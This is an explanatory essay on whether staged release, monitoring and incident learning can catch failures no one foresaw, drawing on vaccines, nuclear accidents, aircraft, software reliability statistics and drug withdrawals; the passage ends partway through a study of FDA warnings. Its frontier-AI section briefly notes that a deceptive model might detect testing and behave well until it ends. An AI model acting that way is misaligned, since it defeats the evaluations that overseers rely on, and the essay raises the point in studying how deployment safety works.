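# Can staged deployment, monitoring and incident learning manage the unforeseeable failures of complex technologies?

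## What does it mean to manage a failure that nobody foresaw?

Engineers, doctors and regulators try to find the faults of a new technology before its release, but they miss some. One way to handle the rest is to release the technology in steps, watch what happens, and correct what goes wrong before going further. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, an infant vaccine against the stomach infection rotavirus, and by June 1999 doctors and nurses had given about 1.5 million doses. In July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel into itself, and in October the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

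### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

Some people may have foreseen that the rotavirus vaccine could cause intussusception. CDC's July notice, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants in the trials before licensing and one among 4,633 in the comparison group, a difference that chance could explain. The package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect. Yet *Rotavirus Vaccines*, a later review, describes the confirmed link as a surprise to specialists in the field. CDC eventually estimated one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. At that rate, a trial of this size would produce only one or two extra cases, so the suspicion could not be confirmed without giving the vaccine to many more children.

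A failure is unforeseen if the people responsible did not anticipate it, whether or not they could have. It is unforeseeable if no reasonable analysis or test available before release would have revealed it. The difference determines which remedy could work.

Sometimes the knowledge needed to prevent a failure already exists. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five kinds of technological risk, describes the case of the pesticide leptophos. The Environmental Protection Agency approved it for lettuce and tomatoes in 1974 despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders, and rescinded the approval after workers at a Texas plant that made the pesticide developed severe nervous disorders. A gradual release would have risked harming people to learn what the existing evidence already showed. Preventing that kind of failure requires getting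 the evidence to decision-makers and making them weigh it. If nobody has the knowledge but a feasible test would supply it, prevention requires running the test.

Real use becomes the main source of information only when neither would have helped, and even then incident reports may not expose the problem. According to Morone and Woodhouse, when manufacturers began selling the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, no one suspected any effect on the atmosphere. The damage was too diffuse for anyone to notice it as an accident, and the warning came from scientists working with theory and computer models.

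Whether a failure counts as unforeseeable depends a good deal on how one interprets "reasonable" in the definition. After a disaster, critics can usually find someone who worried about something similar, and the firm involved has a strong incentive to say that nobody could have known. RotaShield is a borderline case because experts had named the hazard, but the trials were too small to measure it.

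### One loop and four conditions

Staged deployment means releasing a technology in steps of increasing size or freedom, with each step depending on what the last one showed. Exposure, the amount of real use so far, grows with each step and can be counted in patients, flights, hours, machines or queries. Monitoring means continually collecting and reviewing evidence about a technology in use. It produces signals, which are patterns in the data that suggest a problem and call for investigation. A signal is weaker than a finding. For example, the 15 RotaShield reports, taken alone, were about as many cases as chance would produce.

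An incident is an event in which a technology in use or under test causes harm or acts outside its intended limits. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not, and a precursor is an earlier, milder event that shares causes with a later serious one. Incident learning means finding the causes of incidents and near misses and changing designs, tests or rules to prevent a recurrence. In the meantime, the people in charge may need a rollback, which means withdrawing a release or returning to an earlier version.

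Together these make a loop. A developer releases to a few users and monitors them. If a signal appears, the developer investigates and, if necessary, rolls back the release. After finding a cause, the developer changes the design or the rules, and only then releases to more users. The parts do little on their own. Slow release only postpones failures if the company collects no data, and even excellent data only records injuries if the company has already released to everybody.

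Monitoring mostly finds associations, and working out their causes is a separate task. Harremoës (2003), in *The Need to Account for Uncertainty in Public Decision Making*, contrasts trial and error, which rests on association, with predictive design, which rests on causality. Someone has to explain an association before an engineer can design the fault out, but a regulator can sometimes act on the association alone, as the CDC did when it recommended postponing RotaShield vaccinations.

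The regulation of gene splicing in the 1970s came close to the full loop. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, began by prohibiting six classes of experiment. For the others, it required physical containment and biological containment, which meant using organisms unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory if they escaped. As experience grew, the agency allowed more experiments at lower levels of containment, and it eventually dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment rules. Morone and Woodhouse regard this as their most complete example of a system for averting catastrophe. The case shows that regulators can relax rules in steps. It doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious failure in time, because by Morone and Woodhouse's account the thousands of experiments had produced no known health problem.

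For the loop to work, four things have to be true:

1. The failure shows itself while exposure is still small.
2. Someone notices it.
3. People can contain or reverse the harm.
4. They apply the lesson before the next expansion.

Whether a failure appears early depends partly on how rare it is and partly on latency, the time between a use and the harm it causes. Suppose the number of users doubles every six months and the harm takes three years to appear. By the time the first users fall ill, 64 times as many people have been exposed. Latency was very short for RotaShield, where most of the infants in the reports became ill within a week of a dose. Morone and Woodhouse note that persuasive evidence of harm from the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence about lead and asbestos took longer.

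A failure is noticed only if someone has a reason to look. American beekeepers saw their bees dying soon after farmers began spraying arsenic-based pesticides in the 1870s. Orchard owners needed the bees for pollination, early entomologists confirmed the beekeepers' complaint with simple tests, and by the 1890s official advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Growers quickly complied. Nobody had planned any of this, but the case met all four conditions well enough: the harm was visible, the people who saw it depended on the bees for their livelihoods, the bees could recover, and the remedy only delayed spraying by a few weeks.

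Morone and Woodhouse give four reasons why trial and error can break down with environmental hazards. The trials may cover enormous areas, even the whole planet. Errors may be irreversible, as when a species dies out or an aquifer needs centuries to recover. Feedback may come late. There may also be too many hazards to watch; more than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use in the United States when they wrote. These reasons have more to do with whether people can see a failure early and undo it than with whether people who know of a failure will act before the technology spreads further.

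### Collingridge, Wildavsky and the precautionary reply

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because firms have invested, other systems depend on the product, and people with an interest in keeping it have organised.

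Staged deployment is an attempt to gain some of the knowledge that usually comes later while a technology is still easy to change. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, concerning time, knowledge and power. Releasing in steps helps with time and knowledge but does not by itself address power, since a firm that dislikes what the second step revealed may still decide on the third. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposes a legal answer in which agencies would impose moratoria on risky new technologies while they organised experiments, so that evidence and rules arrived before the industry had the political strength to block them. The article applies this scheme to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles.

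Collingridge also had an answer, which was to prefer technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct at a low "control cost", the expense of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out wrong. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one built on a few very large ones, though it loses some economies of scale. The warning signs are long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and Collingridge found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling complain that authors who cite the dilemma rarely engage with this answer. They also find a gap in it, because Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say but did not explain how to decide who they are or how they would get one. Staged deployment has the same gap, because someone must judge whether the last step went well.

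The dilemma can be overstated. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines some forty years and concludes that industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well. They did so where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, and where they could build precautions into equipment and routines, as in aviation and nuclear power. They had more difficulty with newly identified mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and diffuse, weakly defined capabilities. The article cautions that even in the successes, control often lagged behind the growth of the harmful activity before catching up, which counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

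The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same ignorance. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident began, he wrote, "Without error there is no learning", and argued that a rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error forbids anything new. He distinguished the strategy of anticipation, which tries to identify dangers and prevent them before they occur, from that of resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties once they arise.

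In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued for leaning towards resilience, partly because people can imagine endless harms but few of them occur, and guarding against all of them uses up the resources needed to respond to those few. Precautions can also be dangerous. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each safety device added to a reactor interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that create a new threat. And a society that refuses a new technology forgoes whatever safety it would have brought.

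Wildavsky's position was more qualified than his slogans suggest. In the letter, he concedes that relying entirely on resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and says he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy supply. According to Short's (1990) review essay, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky's book accepts anticipation where people can predict the change and also know what to do about it. Short quotes its advice to "sample the unknown in small doses", which is close to a definition of staged deployment.

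Precautionary writers reply that some doses are not small. According to a background paper for NWMO, Canada's nuclear waste organisation, the essence of precaution is to give public health and the environment more benefit of the doubt than the activities that may threaten them. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and gives little attention to who suffers from the errors. In Short's view, Wildavsky wrongly relies on companies' short-term interests being compatible with honest learning, an assumption that has often failed when researchers examined it. Short adds that the biosphere may be approaching a threshold of damage beyond which it cannot recover, and that trial and error is impossible to continue after an irreversible failure.

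The two sides mostly agree on monitoring. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a precautionary document based on historical cases, recommends long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, which Wildavsky's method depends on just as much. They disagree about what must happen before the first trial and about who has to prove what.

Morone and Woodhouse's historical evidence gives some support to each position. They had expected trial and error to be unsuitable for toxic chemicals because of long delays and severe consequences. But with pesticides they found many sources of feedback and repeated corrections, and the delays slowed learning without stopping it. They attributed the good record partly to luck, however, and partly to consequences that had yet to arrive. Reactor regulators never relied on ordinary trial and error. They assumed that errors would occur and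 required designs that could withstand them. The most defensible version of Wildavsky's position is probably the approach in the gene-splicing rules, which required containment first and allowed learning within it.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as successive versions of GPT and Claude. Such a model learns patterns from large amounts of data and can perform many tasks, from answering medical questions to writing software. Its developers train its behaviour instead of programming it line by line, so they cannot know in advance everything it will do. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps, such as running programs or using websites, with little or no human direction at each one.

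A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a product or model before people put it to real use. For a drug this is a clinical trial, and for an airliner it is a series of test flights. For an AI model it may be a set of questions, a simulated task, or an attempt by testers to provoke harmful behaviour. Testers benefit from knowing what the product is for, which is hard to specify for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most AI risk standards date from a time when systems were narrow and had defined purposes, and that methods for anticipating the misuse of general-purpose models remain immature.

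*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave early reasons to expect that such tests would miss some dangers. Some risks arise only once a model interacts with other systems, organisations and malicious users. A deceptive model might infer that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. A model can also become more capable after release, when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, so the product in use is no longer quite the one the developer evaluated.

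Their remedy follows the same loop, with responses ranging from mild restrictions to a full rollback. A developer can block particular users, limit how often they query the model, remove a feature, prohibit a use, or even shut the model down. These responses require the developer to still control access. Once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model), it has no practical way to recall them.

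## Why do tests before release miss some failures?

Testers miss some failures because they look for the wrong thing, and others because they don't test enough. Sociologists have mostly studied how engineers come to look for the wrong thing. The amount of testing needed to find a failure can be calculated, and for rare failures it is usually far more than anyone can do before release.

### Normal accidents

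On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, it was the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive release had no detectable health effects. The sociologist Charles Perrow based a general theory of accidents on the meltdown, first in articles and then in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

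Ohio University's *Book Review* of that work describes the sequence of events. The reactor core heated water in a sealed primary circuit, which passed its heat to a secondary circuit, where steam drove the turbine. The accident began when the pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked through a seal and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators, who took eight minutes to discover the problem.

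The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a core keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the primary circuit, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated that it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. All of this happened within thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons of cooling water, a third of the reactor's supply.

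The operators made matters worse by following their training. Another set of pumps was forcing cold water into the core, and from the instrument readings, a surge tank called the pressurizer seemed about to fill up, which could have burst pipes. So the operators cut back the flow. The core was boiling dry, but they had no gauge that showed its water level.

Each of these faults was ordinary. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), cites testimony that a plant with one or two thousand valves will sometimes have one or two in the wrong position for no good reason. Engineers can test every valve and pump, but they cannot test every combination. A thousand parts that can each fail make about half a million pairs and more than 41 billion sets of four. The nuclear industry recognised this limit when it divided accidents into simple and complex ones and trained operators only for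 the simple ones.

Perrow argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling make such accidents inevitable. Interactive complexity means that separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected, sometimes disabling both a component and its backup. Tight coupling means that a disturbance in one part quickly affects the others, with little slack in between. At Three Mile Island the steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in other manufacturers' designs.

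Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives the example of a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, since the collapse of the sociology department will not immediately bring down physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, because a stoppage halts everything in a way that anyone can see and understand. Perrow classed nuclear plants as both highly complex and very tightly coupled. By calling their accidents "normal", he meant that they were inevitable, not that they were common.

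### Epistemic accidents

In the accidents Perrow describes, engineers understand individual parts, such as valves, but don't foresee how they will interact. Downer, also a sociologist, describes accidents in which engineers misunderstood the part itself. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of the cabin roof tore off Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died and 65 people were injured, but the pilots landed the plane.

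Boeing had good reasons to think this could not happen. Its engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them. They also divided the aluminium skin into ten-inch panels bordered by straps, so that a tear would stop at a strap and the skin would flap open, letting the pressure out gently. They expected the worst tear to come from a broken engine blade, and designed the fuselage to survive a 40-inch tear.

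They tested these beliefs too. They drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open safely. They pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks. Later they acquired and tested an old airframe, and the results again matched their predictions.

The engineers assumed that a fuselage's wear depended on its number of flights. Flight 243's aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years in warm, salty air. The glue between its metal sheets had bonded badly, so salt water got into the gaps and caused corrosion, which put stress on the rivets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and then abruptly joined into a single crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps did not stop. The test fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. Another 150,000 cycles of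 the same test would probably have made the engineers more confident in their mistaken assumption.

Downer calls a failure an epistemic accident when it occurs because a technological assumption was wrong, even though people had reasonable grounds for holding it. Tests can miss such errors because they have to leave out most real-world conditions, and engineers use the theory they are testing to decide what to leave out. A perfect test of the 737 would have needed hundreds of aircraft, every plausible manufacturing flaw and climate, and several decades.

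Whether Aloha 243 was unforeseeable is debatable. The official investigators blamed the airline's "deficient" maintenance programme, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that caused cracking. Downer concedes that knowledgeable readers may prefer a more conventional explanation, but says the argument does not depend on this case, because if even the best-founded engineering beliefs are sometimes false, some accidents of this kind must happen. That seems right, but it does not show how common such accidents are. Downer also acknowledges that companies could use the idea to escape blame, and offers no rule for telling an epistemic accident from a negligent one.

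In Downer's account, a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen again, and engineers learn nothing new from it because they already know that valves stick. An epistemic accident reveals a weakness they did not know about, and it is likely to recur because every aircraft of the same design and age has that weakness. When a de Havilland Comet airliner broke up over the sea in 1954, investigators could not determine why. A second Comet crashed four months later from the same cause, metal fatigue at the corners of its square windows, and manufacturers have avoided square windows ever since.

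Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common where a design goes beyond established theory and experience. This would explain why aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials despite their advantages. The makers had decades of knowledge about how aluminium sheet behaves, much of it from crashes, and would have had to start again with composites.

### The high-reliability reply

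In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with hardly any disasters. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. As a rough criterion, Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not.

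Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because an action in one part immediately affects the rest. If the system is also complex, its operators need to be able to act on their own, because nobody at the centre can predict what they will face. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. The Berkeley researchers found organisations that appeared to switch between the two, following the hierarchy in routine work and letting the person with the relevant expertise take charge in an emergency.

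Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, and two colleagues later described the habits behind this as a form of collective mindfulness. Staff treat a small anomaly as a sign that something is wrong with the system, distrust simple explanations, and report errors promptly. These organisations cannot learn about their worst failures by trial and error, because even one would be unacceptable, so they try to learn as much as possible from small ones.

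An obvious weakness of this research is that it began with organisations that already had good records. Without a comparison group of organisations that had the same habits and failed anyway, it is hard to say which habits mattered. The organisations studied also had stable tasks and very frequent feedback. A carrier crew launches and recovers aircraft day after day, but the developer of a new product has no such experience when the first customer arrives.

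In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow's theory because the military had discipline, money, multiple safeguards and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. Yet he found a long series of near misses in the archives.

On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm sounded as an order to launch because of a wiring fault, and pilots of nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway before an officer stopped them. In 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland.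 It was there to watch the station so that commanders could tell a technical fault from an attack. If it had hit the station, the crash might have caused the kind of false alarm that this safeguard was meant to prevent.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. The high-reliability school still seems to deserve some credit, though, because in each of these cases something or someone did prevent the catastrophe. The record shows that dangerous interactions were more common than official accounts had suggested, but it cannot show whether good organisation or luck stopped them from going further.

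### What the theories imply for staged deployment

If Perrow is right, a trouble-free first stage is little evidence that the next will be trouble-free. Each dangerous combination of faults is so rare that it will probably not occur in the first few plants, and later plants will have different ones. Monitoring doesn't help much either, because minor faults are constant and people can tell which ones mattered only in hindsight. At Three Mile Island, so many alarms were sounding that the operators had to switch some off. On this view, the useful steps are to loosen the coupling between the system's parts, so that people have time to work out what is happening, or to decide against building the system.

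Downer's account is more favourable to staging. If every unit shares the same hidden weakness, the first failure is a warning about all the others, and it is much better to get that warning with ten aircraft in service than with a thousand. But this requires the early units to be older, or in harder use, than the rest of the fleet, and someone has to recover the wreckage and find the cause. The Aloha aircraft had been flying for about nineteen years before it failed, and few companies would hold back sales for that long.

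The high-reliability researchers would rely on the people doing the monitoring. They think small anomalies carry information, provided staff are alert and free to report them. On this view, an organisation could expand too fast even if its product had performed well, because new staff would not yet know what normal operation looked like.

These predictions differ, but Perrow's is hard to test. Perrow called normal accidents rare, so a long quiet period does not count against the theory. When an accident occurs, analysts can argue about whether it was normal. Perrow excluded the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak and Chernobyl, which leaves few famous cases apart from Three Mile Island, and even that one is doubtful. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins re-examined it in 2001 and attributed it to management failures, especially in passing on information. A very similar sequence had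 also occurred at an Ohio plant eighteen months before, so the accident does not look much like a unique coincidence.

Downer answers that the normal accident is an ideal type, useful for thinking about systems even if people disagree about particular cases. In his 1981 article, Perrow wrote that at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents had preceded Three Mile Island, and he forecast about sixteen more in the next five years, or roughly 400 reactor-years of operation. But the article does not define a near accident, so a supporter and a critic could both claim to be right about the same five years. The theory is probably more useful for identifying systems that leave operators little time to respond than for predicting how often those systems will fail.

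### The rule of three

Suppose none of these difficulties applies. The testers know exactly what failure looks like, the tests resemble real use, and each use independently has the same small chance of failing. How much can the testers learn if every test passes?

Call the chance of failure per use p. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against it. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

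(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n uses without a failure.

A developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Even if the RotaShield trials had found no cases of intussusception, the upper bound would have been about 3 in 10,000, which is higher than the vaccine's actual rate.

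Ohio University's review reports that the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, but fewer than 35 came from reactors of that size. Thirty-five reactor-years without a meltdown would be compatible with a rate as high as one every twelve reactor-years.

The same formula shows when a rare failure is likely to appear. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, suppose a failure has a 1 in 100,000 chance per use, and the product goes through 3,000 tests, then a limited release of 50,000 uses, then a general release of a million.

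| Step | Uses | Chance of at least one failure | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 3,000 | 3% | 0.03 |
| Limited release | 50,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| General release | 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

The tests will almost certainly miss this failure. The limited release is much more likely to reveal it, but will still more likely than not show nothing, and about ten failures will then occur after general release. The limited release would need about 300,000 uses to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, and the expected number of failures in that many uses is three. Waiting for failures to occur may be reasonable if they corrupt three documents, but not if they cause three explosions.

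The table also assumes that someone notices every failure. If users report only one in ten, the rate of reported failures falls to 1 in a million uses. The limited release then has about a 5% chance of producing a report. The developer would need three million uses for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and about thirty failures would occur during those uses.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would have to drive its self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Ten thousand cars could do it in 46 days. That is a strong argument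 for learning from a large deployment, but it would put ten thousand cars on the road before anyone knew whether they were safe enough.

Testers can often do better than random sampling. They can look for the situations most likely to cause trouble, or subject a part to far more stress than it will meet in service, since a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that these methods work much less well for software, which fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and usually has no single stress that an engineer can increase.

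### The limits of reliability testing

American aviation rules required certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how much testing it would take to show that a computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

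They then examined two shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate during debugging. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs when the record began, and on fewer than one in a thousand after programmers had removed several more bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once 23 bugs had been removed. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

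The other shortcut was redundancy, where, for example, three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. That would solve the problem, but Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. A plausible reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

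Testing cannot confirm the assumption that failures are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers who assumed independence would expect a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, when the true rate was once in ten million. They could run the system for a hundred years, see no joint failures, and still believe it was about a thousand times safer than it was. The same caution applies to any safeguards described as independent.

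Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. Their formula for the chance that it runs without failure for a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Even odds of a further billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free observation first.

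Littlewood and Strigini considered whether what observers usually know before testing could make up for the limits of the tests. A company's good record with similar products gives only limited assurance. If its method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other evidence, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Mathematical proofs can show that a program meets its specification, but they can't show that the specification describes the real world correctly. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they judged that it doesn't help enough to demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands.

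Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that appear most often are found and removed first, leaving those that appear more rarely. In data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time between failures was 289 units after the fortieth failure and 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had improved less than fourfold, while the total running time needed to achieve it had grown almost twelvefold.

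A 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, found that about a third of the faults in some large software systems each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running time. Testing is unlikely to find any particular fault of this kind. But if 5,000 customers run the software around the clock, one of them will encounter it about once a year, and a system may contain many such faults.

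Adams's data also suggested that, after a long enough history of fixes, each new fix was as likely to make a system less reliable as more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad fix could do any amount of damage, so a repaired program needs a long new period of trouble-free running before anyone can trust it as much as the old version. A developer who corrects a fault and moves straight on to a larger release can no longer rely on all the evidence from the previous stage.

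Highly reliable products can still exist. The Bell telephone company's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were because they had used a great many of them. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a long series of small improvements, each left in service long enough to build up a convincing record, could in principle produce the same confidence in other products. They warned that this would work only if the parts interacted in simple, well-understood ways, a condition much like the one Perrow had found missing in nuclear plants.

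In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held. Faster computers could simulate far more hours of operation, but this made it more important to know whether the simulation and the program that judged its results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. They mentioned the option of accepting a less demanding requirement at the start of a system's life, but insisted that this would be a social and political decision about acceptable risk and that nobody should present it as a technical finding.

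### Estimating what remains unseen

The rule of three applies to a failure that testers can describe. Developers also want to know how likely the next incident is to be of a kind they have never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to estimate this during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953.

The method is to sort past incidents by kind and count the kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15%. If the company later has 1,000 incidents on record, and 20 are the only ones of their kind, the estimate falls to 2%.

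Suppose the 200 incidents had arrived in random order. The last one would have been of a new kind only if no other incident in the record was of the same kind. Any of the 200 was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was new equals the share of incidents that are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is almost the same.

The estimate is the share of incidents that will be new, not the chance that any given use will go wrong in a new way. If the company has one incident per 10,000 uses, a 15% share means a new kind of incident about once in 67,000 uses. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new kind will be. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its incidents, since an investigator who treats every incident as unique will always get 100%.

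Within those limits, the method can roughly indicate whether a company's failures fit Downer's account or Perrow's. If most failures come from shared hidden weaknesses, as in Downer's account, the same kinds will recur and the estimate will fall as the record grows. If most come from unrepeatable combinations, as in Perrow's, one-of-a-kind incidents will keep occurring, the estimate will stay high, and more experience of the same sort will not end the surprises.

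The method assumes that the product and the way people use it stay the same, so that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. But a new version can introduce new kinds of failure, and new customers can use the product in ways that earlier ones never tried. Frontier AI fits this assumption poorly because developers replace their models often and users keep giving them new tasks. Evaluations have already missed failures that later appeared in use. A developer could restart the count with each version, but it would then have the fewest incidents just after a release, when it most needs the estimate.

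## Do serious problems really appear late?

If serious failures usually take years to appear, a company could complete every step of a careful release before anyone noticed the first failure. Medicines are a good test case because there are public records of when regulators approved each drug and added later warnings.

### Rarity, latency and change

Some failures appear late because they are rare, and finding them requires observing more uses. By the rule of three, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 30,000 patients. Reaching that many patients takes six years if 5,000 people a year start taking the drug, but less than four months if 100,000 do. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, most of the main trials behind approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enrol fewer than 1,000 patients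 and follow them for six months or less.

Other failures appear late because the harm is slow to develop. If a drug causes a cancer that takes twenty years to appear, giving it to ten times as many people in the first year will reveal little any sooner and will put ten times as many people at risk. Researchers have to wait, or use a test that can detect an earlier stage of the damage.

Failures can also appear late because something has changed since release. An aircraft ages, or customers find a new use for a product. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) describes the case of cisapride, which the FDA approved for adults with night-time acid reflux. Many paediatricians then prescribed it to infants, 24 of whom reportedly died. A larger or longer trial in adults might not have revealed the risk to infants. The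 remedy is to treat each new group of users as a new release, with its own tests and a small initial rollout. For ageing, as the Aloha accident suggested, the remedy is to keep a few units well ahead of the rest in wear.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers slimming drugs that companies or regulators withdrew. The median time from launch to the first published report was 5.5 years for drugs that harmed the heart and 15 years for drugs that people abused. Abuse may take longer to appear because people first have to discover that a drug can be abused. The comparison is rough because the drugs worked in different ways and reporting became faster over the decades.

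### Warnings and withdrawals after approval

Lasser and colleagues examined the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a standard collection of drug labels, for new boxed warnings, the strongest warnings the FDA can require. They also counted the drugs that the FDA or the manufacturer withdrew for safety reasons. Forty-five drugs gained a boxed warning and 16 were withdrawn. Five of these drugs had both outcomes, so 56 drugs, or about 10%, had at least one.

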